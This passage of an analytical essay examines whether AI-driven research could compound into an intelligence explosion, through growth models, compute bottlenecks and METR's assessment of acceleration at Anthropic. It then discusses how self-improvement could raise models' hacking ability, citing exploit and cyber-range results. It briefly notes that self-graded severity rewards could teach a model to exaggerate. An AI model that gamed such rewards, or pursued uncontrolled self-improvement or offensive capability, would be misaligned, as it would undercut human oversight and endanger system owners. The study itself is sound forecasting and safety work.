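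Anthropic had picked these moments because the person had chosen badly, so the model had an easy opponent. On a separate set of 127 moments in which the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose both rates apply to Mythos Preview and people choose badly in a fraction q of all such moments. The model then wins more than half overall only if

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.5,

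which means that q must be above 0.68. Unless Anthropic's researchers go wrong more than two thirds of the time, they are still better at this than the model.

The model can be useful well before it reaches that point. A researcher who asks it for a second opinion and can recognise the better of two ideas will avoid some bad decisions without giving up the good ones. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months suggests that the skill can improve, although a single comparison by an AI judge is weak evidence for a trend.

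Anthropic mainly replies that AI rarely advances through great insights. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Some outside evidence supports this. METR attributes about 80 percent of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. But Salvaggio points out that the estimate has substantial uncertainty and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

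The reply is right about how much of the work is incremental, but incremental work needs judgment too. Seven in ten of the untrained Qwen model's proposals made results worse, even though each was a small change to an existing recipe. An agent can make up for poor choices by trying everything only when each trial takes little compute, and nobody can try 25,600 variations of a frontier training run.

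A better answer to the objection, suggested by Lin and colleagues' results, is that some research judgment can be learned from a modest number of experiments. Their proposer learned to choose among changes when a single number soon shows which was best. No such number shows whether a field is working on the wrong problem, and finding out may take years. There is fairly good evidence that models are acquiring the narrower skill, but little evidence yet about the broader one.

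Anthropic also argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to choose well, because each person could direct far more work. But the time people spend choosing and judging limits the speedup. If choosing and judging take up 10 percent of a project's time and AI does the rest 20 times as fast, the project takes 0.10 + 0.90/20 = 0.145 of the original time, which makes it about 7 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, the project would be only 10 times as fast. To go beyond that, people would have to spend less time choosing and judging, or models would have to take over some of it.

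## When improvements compound, and what has been measured

Faster research can lead to a long series of improvements or a short one, and the first improvement looks the same in both cases. Suppose a round of work makes a system 25 percent better. If every later round also adds 25 percent, the system reaches about 3.05 times its starting level after five rounds (1.25⁵) and keeps improving. If each gain is instead half the previous one (12.5 percent, then 6.25 percent, and so on), the system never passes about 1.6 times its starting level.

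| Round | Level if every gain is 25% | Level if gains halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 9.31 | 1.59 |

If each round of self-improvement adds 25 percent, the gains compound, but the percentage gained per year rises only if the rounds get shorter. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described requires that yearly percentage to keep rising.

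### A growth model and its threshold

Economists have an equation for the progress of research that also suits AI. It gives the speed at which software improves:

dA/dt = k·A^(1−b)·L^m

- A is the level of the software, measured by how much a fixed set of chips can do with it. When A doubles, the developer can get the same result from half the compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is research labour, the amount of thinking that people or AI systems put into improving the software.
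- m measures how much extra labour helps. With m = 1, twice the labour doubles the speed. With m = 0.5, it adds only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and queue for the same chips.
- b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.
- k is a constant that sets the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k·L^m/A^b. With b = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts that rate by 29 percent unless labour grows to make up for it.

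Human labour grows only as fast as a company can hire, but AI labour can grow as the software improves. If each AI researcher needs half as much compute, a developer can run twice as many on the same chips. If AI does all the research, L is therefore proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(m−b). As the software improves, this rate rises if the ratio r = m/b is greater than 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is less than 1. When the rate falls, the software still gets better, but more and more slowly.

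The table shows how long each doubling of A takes if b = 0.5 and the first one takes 12 months.

| m | r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12 months | 12.9 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 12 months | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

An r above 1 does not have to mean a sudden explosion. With r = 1.2, the fourth doubling still takes almost ten months. Taken literally, the equation has A reaching infinity after about 15 years with r = 1.2, and after less than three and a half years with r = 2. No real system can do that, so some limit missing from the equation would have to stop the process first.

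The proportionality between L and A is also a simplification, because better software may produce cleverer AI researchers as well as more of them. Labour would then grow faster than A, and the loop could accelerate even with r slightly below 1.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe m or b directly, but past growth gives some evidence about their ratio, r = m/b. If labour grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at the point where L^m and A^b rise equally fast. From then on, A doubles r times for every doubling of labour, so a researcher can estimate r from just the growth rates of the software and of the labour behind it.

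Suppose a field's research labour doubles every year and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 8 months. Software efficiency then doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of labour, so r is 1.5. If the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, r could be anywhere from 2.4 to 0.9. An ordinary amount of uncertainty is therefore enough to leave open the main question, which is whether r is above 1.

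Published estimates have the same problem. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used a central value of 1.2 in its 2025 modelling, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software fall on both sides of 1. Its estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8.

These estimates of r may also be too high for predicting what would happen with a fixed number of chips. In the years they cover, researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, and the calculation probably credits some of the progress that came from those chips to the researchers' labour.

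### The part of the work that stays slow

The growth model lets research labour increase without limit, but AI may speed up only some of the work. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out the consequence for parallel computing in 1967. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If AI makes 80 percent of research 8 times faster, the whole becomes 1/(0.2 + 0.1) = 3.3 times faster. Even if that 80 percent took no time at all, the whole could never become more than 5 times faster. The tenfold ceiling on a project in which people spend 10 percent of the time choosing and judging is another case of Amdahl's law.

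Under Amdahl's law, steady progress in AI produces shrinking gains. When 80 percent of the work is automated, doubling the speedup of that part from 8-fold to 16-fold raises the overall speedup from 3.3-fold to 4-fold, a gain of 20 percent. Doubling it again adds 11 percent. A developer would gain much more by automating more of the work. If the automated part stayed at an 8-fold speedup, raising its share from 80 to 95 percent would raise the overall speedup from 3.3-fold to 5.9-fold. This is why arguments for an intelligence explosion usually begin at full automation, where no slow part remains.

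Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied this kind of reasoning to the code that Anthropic's engineers produce. If engineers used to spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, then even instantaneous coding could only double their output. But the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024. Either the other work limited output less than assumed, or the additional code needed less thought. Writing more code also lets a team test more ideas without improving the ideas themselves, so eight times as much code could produce a much smaller increase in useful research. Kwa stresses that the assumptions are his own and that others at METR disagree.

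### Can thinking replace experiments?

Even fully automated research would need chips for its experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the objection that progress may reach a point where no amount of extra research labour speeds it up without more compute. How soon this happens depends on how well labour can replace experiments. A team with plenty of labour but few chips can analyse old results more carefully, predict which ideas will fail, and design smaller tests. Nobody knows how far these methods can make up for a shortage of chips.

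Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula combines research compute K and labour L into total research effort:

effort = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At σ = 0, labour and compute are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, so adding one is useless without adding the other. At high values of σ, either can largely replace the other. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits total effort, however much labour is added. The table gives total effort as labour grows and compute (K) stays at 1.

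| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 36 | none |

An r above 1 is therefore not enough to keep the loop from slowing down. If σ is below 1 and nothing gets more out of the chips, the loop will run into the ceiling and slow down, however productive research has been in the past. The exact ceilings in the table assume that labour and compute matter equally at the start. A laboratory with far more chips than its staff can use well would have a higher ceiling.

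Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys more of it to the extent that it can replace researchers. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, the company should use about six times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2.6, and the same amount if σ is zero.

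They fitted two versions of the model and got opposite answers. In the baseline version, which counts all research compute alike, σ was about 2.6, so labour and compute are good substitutes and the bottleneck is weak. In the other version, σ was close to zero, so extra labour is almost useless without extra compute.

The two versions define an experiment differently. Over the decade, chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more compute per researcher. The baseline version treats this as substituting compute for researchers. The second version assumes that a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the largest current model, and the largest models also became much larger over the decade. If a company has 100 times as much research compute but its largest model takes 100 times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. By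 this measure, experiments became more expensive, and the companies barely changed how many they ran per researcher.

The disagreement is therefore about AI research more than about statistics. If small experiments predict what will work in large models, the baseline figure is closer to the truth. Researchers rely on small experiments every day, but some ideas fail when they scale them up, so the true value probably lies between the two figures. The data can't narrow it down much further, because they come from four companies and end before AI agents did much of the research. An intelligence explosion would also involve ratios of labour to chips far outside anything those companies had tried.

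### An acceleration driven by software alone

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the main case that a fixed supply of chips would not stop AI systems from improving themselves. It starts with an AI system that can do all the work of AI development. Based on past returns to software research, it concludes that each improvement would speed up later ones enough to overcome diminishing returns. The first such systems might then create dramatically more advanced ones within months, with no new hardware.

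Forethought considers the shortage of compute for experiments a real obstacle, but one with plausible workarounds. For example, better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more and more experiments. If A doubles and a given experiment then needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many. The fixed compute budget also stops the largest models from taking ever more compute to train. This removes the effect behind Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate, but not the need for large experiments.

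The other obstacle is time. Training a new generation can take months, which limits how often the loop can repeat. The developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the software becomes four times as efficient, for example, a four-month run could be cut to two months and still be equivalent to using twice the old compute. Each generation would then gain less capability, but the developer could train more generations per year. Changes to a scaffold need no training run, though their gains have so far tended to stall.

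Sceptics can reply that past returns are a poor guide, because the estimates of r come from a period when easy improvements were plentiful, and r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. An acceleration could therefore end after a few doublings.

They can also question whether experiments remain as informative when they use less compute. Some algorithms may show their value only in training runs larger than any yet attempted. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would never discover these algorithms, however many small tests they ran. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who has done much to develop the case for a software explosion, takes this possibility seriously. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he calls such an explosion "far from inevitable".

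### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders could test these theories only on old data and whatever the companies chose to publish. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied the question using Anthropic's internal records, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They could not try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline requests. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

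The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most Anthropic employees could use the model, so the data include models that were never released to the public. The slope since October 2025 is about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 from March 2024 until then.

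METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains several versions of the result, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
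| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two possible explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned for benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the comparison with other developers is misleading instead. The overall judgement also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR warns that scores on several of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum.

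METR guesses that AI help causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence and calls the estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks other factors helped in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that some answers in informal staff polls put AI's help as high as 12 times, but METR gave these answers little weight because respondents hadn't thought much about them.

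If the 80 percent is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, and AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation with the 1.4 figure gives 1.3 times. Both are large effects for a technology that, according to METR, could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

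Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

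There are still reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's private figures also support it. The company said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

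### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, sets out the argument in steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If software normally supplies half of all progress and compute growth doesn't change, software has to improve 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If it supplies two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.

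Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ = 1, effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute. Doubling effort on the same chips therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra puts the labour boost needed by late 2026 at perhaps 10 times, because improvements have also become harder to find during a year of faster progress.

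Cotra notes that this fits the staff's figure of about 12. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR distrusted those polls and she says her figure could be substantially too high or too low. If σ were below 1, the same speed-up would take even more labour or be impossible.

That gives a way to test the compute bottleneck. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed achieved mainly with more labour rules out the strictest views of the bottleneck. The calculation supports him if the 1.9 figure is right, because AI's share of the acceleration would then have made software progress 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, above the ceiling of 2 for σ = 0.5. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, software progress would be only 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, and a ceiling of 2 would still be possible. In either case, the bottleneck could appear later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,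 2026) reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of this analysis too.

Davidson divides the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better models. He became much more confident in the first step, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in labour. He became slightly more confident in the second, and also in the third, because some recent progress came from new methods that proved unusually productive. He now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

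### Other explanations for the bend in the curve

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents caused the change. The pace of OpenAI's progress on the public index also doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to explain that speedup. Reasoning models learn to work through a problem before answering, through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may just have reached the same method later.

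Progress on three of Epoch AI's four measures of capability sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, which fits this account. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Progress on that index continued at a steady rate, possibly because reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of task.

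If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue along its new, steeper line, as OpenAI's did after 2024, without bending again. METR disagrees and concludes that AI caused most of the current speed-up, but its evidence is not available to others. METR also says that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI help kept it going.

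One large model could also explain part of the change. dprkay (2026) re-plotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fitted quite well. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and no change in the underlying pace. That is harder to believe given the scores of unreleased models, which keep rising steeply after Mythos. Whether the figure is 1.63 or 1.9 makes a considerable difference to the compute bottleneck, and there are too few models to tell which is right.

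### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The trend bends much more sharply in a second set of measurements, from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, records how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. He wanted to give developers a common measure on which to base safety standards.

The measure is log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a text it had not seen. A probability of 50 percent contributes 0.69 and one of 90 percent contributes 0.11, so lower is better.

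Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

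This is more surprising than a bend in a benchmark score. Loss normally falls by less each time a developer multiplies its compute, so steady growth in compute and efficiency should produce a flattening curve. OpenAI must have greatly increased compute, efficiency or both. The curve combines their effects, so it does not show how much of the change came from better research.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform* that doesn't involve AI speeding up the research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models successfully, while it continued to accumulate research ideas and chips. OpenAI solved these problems in about March 2026 with a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. Several larger training runs followed in quick succession. If gw is right, the recent rapid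 progress and the slow years before it are part of one ordinary trend, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the ideas and chips it had accumulated.

That explanation is plausible because the bend coincides with a known event, though gw presents it only as a hypothesis to beat. A few more models would help test it. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate for another year or two, a backlog of old ideas will become a less likely cause.

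The sevenfold figure also isn't directly comparable to the 1.9 for Anthropic, because they measure different things. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Models with similar loss can therefore differ in capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index.

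In 2026 the reverse happened, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but its capability scores did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. One model may predict the next token better than another but gain less from a long chain of reasoning. Until someone confirms this, the fall in loss is evidence of a burst of progress in pretraining, but only weak evidence that the whole research process has sped up.

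### Evidence that r exceeds 1

Even if AI did double Anthropic's pace, that would not show that the loop accelerates by itself. With m = 0.5, a developer that suddenly gets four times its former research labour progresses twice as fast, whatever the value of b. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on both m and b. If AI then does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate falls by about 8 percent with each doubling of the software if r is 0.8, and rises by about 6 percent if r is 1.2.

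The present data are far too imprecise to show differences that small. The interval around METR's main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so its upper end is nearly twice its lower end. The growth rates for r = 0.8 and r = 1.2 would differ by that much only after about five more doublings of the software.

A year at the faster pace is somewhat better evidence than a single jump. Improvements get harder to find, so labour has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady, and it has to grow twice as fast to sustain double the rate. Human hiring did not speed up that much, so AI's contribution probably grew during the year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But the better models that supplied the extra labour came from growing training compute as well as better software. The loop at Anthropic therefore depended partly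 on new chips, whereas r describes what happens without them.

To estimate r, researchers would need a series of measurements over several generations of models:

- how much compute each generation needs to reach the same fixed level of ability, which separates better software from more chips;
- when the developer reached each equal step in efficiency;
- how many chips and people worked on research in the meantime;
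- how much each generation helps researchers, measured in controlled trials instead of polls.

If equal steps keep taking less time after adjusting for additional chips and staff, r is probably above 1. Steps that take longer and longer suggest that r is below 1, even if AI does more of the work each year.

A developer could also test the loop directly. In Anthropic's test, each new Claude model speeds up a small training program, and every model gets the same starting code. This shows that newer models are better at the work, but it doesn't measure how much harder improvements become to find, because each model gets the easy ones again. In a better version, each model would start from the best program its predecessor had written, and all models would have the same compute budget. The gains would then depend on both m and b.

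Some of the necessary data already exist. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic that would be a good start, but the company redacted them, along with other evidence.

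## How self-improvement could speed the growth of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, wrote in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that automating AI research could lead to dangerous abilities sooner, including those needed for offensive cyber operations. Progress could then move faster than the work of measuring the risks and testing safeguards. AISI did not predict that this will happen, and it sees reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up.

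Faster AI research could improve models' hacking ability, though not automatically. The gains could carry over because programming skill is useful in security work, because agents can train on their own verified attempts, or because lower inference costs allow more attempts on the same budget.

### Programming skill carries over

An engineer debugging a training run reads unfamiliar code, predicts what it will do with an unusual input, then runs it to check. Someone looking for a vulnerability does much the same. The overlap is especially close for the chip code that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote to cut its serving costs. Such code works only if the programmer tracks exactly which values are where in memory, and many serious vulnerabilities are mistakes in that tracking.

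The best evidence that general skills carry over to hacking comes from Anthropic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack. The paper attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and says the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws.

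Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a later model, produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In a second test, the models looked for ways to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

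A model that was "not explicitly trained" to hack may still have had relevant training, because any large collection of code includes security fixes and debugging is part of a hacker's job. This supports the idea that programming and hacking share a skill, since a developer who trains a model to program better may also make it better at hacking without intending to.

AISI believes that if hacking ability is a by-product of broader gains, further increases could follow quickly, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took OpenAI's similar results as a sign of a broader trend.

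Two companies reached about the same level of hacking ability within weeks of each other. The by-product theory would predict this, but it would also happen if both had trained for hacking, as OpenAI had with GPT-5.3-Codex. That model improved at hacking but not on OpenAI's research tests, so hacking ability can rise without research ability. It matters more here whether research ability can rise much without hacking ability, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it can't.

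### Training on verified attempts

The results of many security tasks can be checked. A memory-safety flaw, for example, makes a program read or write memory that it shouldn't touch. A monitoring tool can detect this error when the program runs, so an agent's report of such a flaw is easy to confirm. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real.

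A developer can use such checks to reward successful attempts in reinforcement learning. The improved model then solves harder tasks, which provide new training material. This loop passes the recursion test because each gain helps produce the material for the next.

Hacking ability may grow slowly at first, since a model learns little from tasks it never solves. If the model gets eight attempts at each task and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, it will solve only about 8 percent of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.99⁸). With a 20 percent chance per attempt, it will solve about 83 percent. A general improvement in programming could therefore let the model start learning from many security tasks at about the same time, and its hacking ability could then rise faster than its programming ability.

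AI agents can also help create training tasks. Developers buy thousands of simulated work environments, each with a job to do and criteria for success. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) values the training-data industry at $10 billion and argues that agents can speed up the whole process of producing the data, from interviewing human experts onward.

Security has an advantage here because a long public record of old vulnerabilities can supply training material. CyberGym, one of the tests reviewed in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), draws on 1,507 of them. It gives the model a description of a flaw and counts an attempt only if the model's input crashes the faulty version of the program and not the repaired one. The same tasks and scoring would work for training.

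A model can pass these checks with a crash that has little to do with the intended flaw. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym has this weakness. A crash also doesn't show that a flaw is dangerous. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Anthropic ranked flaws by severity using Claude's own ratings, which human experts matched exactly in 89 percent of 198 reports. That is good agreement for sorting reports, but training a model to earn high ratings from itself could teach it to exaggerate severity.

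It is unclear how much of the recent progress came from this kind of training. The training probably contributed to OpenAI's progress, but if Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right, a model can also become a strong hacker without it.

### More attempts for the same money

Cheaper inference increases the number of attempts that a budget can cover. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

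1 − (1 − p)^N.

Sol's work on its own software raised output per dollar by an estimated 44 percent, so a budget that used to cover 100 attempts would cover 144.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | With 100 attempts | With 144 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 87% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The saving makes no practical difference on easy problems, where 100 attempts were already enough, or on impossible ones. It helps on problems in between, but less than a better model would. If a new model raised p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.001 to 0.01, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of the original 100 attempts succeeded.

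The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. If the first copy fails to solve a problem, the others may all fail too. Suppose p is 0.04 for half the problems and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.02, but 100 attempts now succeed on 49 percent of problems and 144 attempts on 50 percent. The gain from cheaper inference falls from eight percentage points to less than one.

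Anthropic's scaffold gives each agent a different file to examine, which makes the attempts less alike. Claude ranks the files beforehand so that agents start with those most likely to contain a flaw. In one search of the operating system OpenBSD, about a thousand runs together cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that could crash a machine remotely, and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be, so the relevant cost is that of the whole search. With 44 percent more output per dollar, the same search would cost less than $14,000.

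A developer's savings reach outside users only if the developer lowers its prices. OpenAI cut the prices of its two smaller GPT-5.6 models but not the price of Sol. So the cheaper attempts with Sol were available mainly to OpenAI, which could use them to test its own systems or train the next model.

### Longer attempts

Extra tokens can also go into one longer attempt, which gives the agent time to explore, notice a mistake and recover. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, measured the effect by raising their usual limits. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and no more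 than $60.

By this rule, a saving the size of Sol's raises the success rate only a little. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Having 44 percent more tokens is roughly half a doubling, which adds about 3 points.

The saving can also be measured by its effect on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon at an 80 percent success rate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so 20 times the tokens gives 7 times the horizon. If the relationship is smooth between those points, 44 percent more tokens would lengthen the horizon by about 27 percent. Under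 AISI's earlier trend, in which the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow that much in about seven weeks.

Seven weeks is a modest head start, but extra tokens are becoming more valuable. AISI found that newer models gain more from them than older ones, which often got stuck and used up the rest of their budget without progress. Newer models can still waste tokens after a fatal mistake, so on hard tasks the average cost per success falls at first as the token limit increases, then rises again.

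Token budgets matter especially for cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a weakly protected company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

These results also show that cheaper inference helps some tasks more than others. Extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Hacking benefits more from cheap inference than many other uses of AI because an agent can check whether an attack worked, which also makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning.

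### How fast hacking ability has grown

AISI calculates time horizons from small, self-contained tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness. It timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The trends in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* use a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that models can be compared over time.

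The research firm Lyptus made a separate estimate with ten professional security experts, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table converts each doubling time into yearly growth.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, made in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024, made in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
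| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR data, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Two groups using different tasks both found that growth has become faster. The software figure that AISI calculated from METR's results is close to the cyber figures, as the shared-skill argument would predict. But better reasoning or larger models would also improve both software and hacking ability.

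The trend does not depend on any one model. Leaving out a single model changes AISI's estimate of 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The testing budget has a larger effect. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

The choice of tasks matters too. An early study of cyber horizons took its long tasks only from hacking competitions. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) proposed adding vulnerabilities from real software, testing each model several times and paying a security expert to estimate how long the tasks take.

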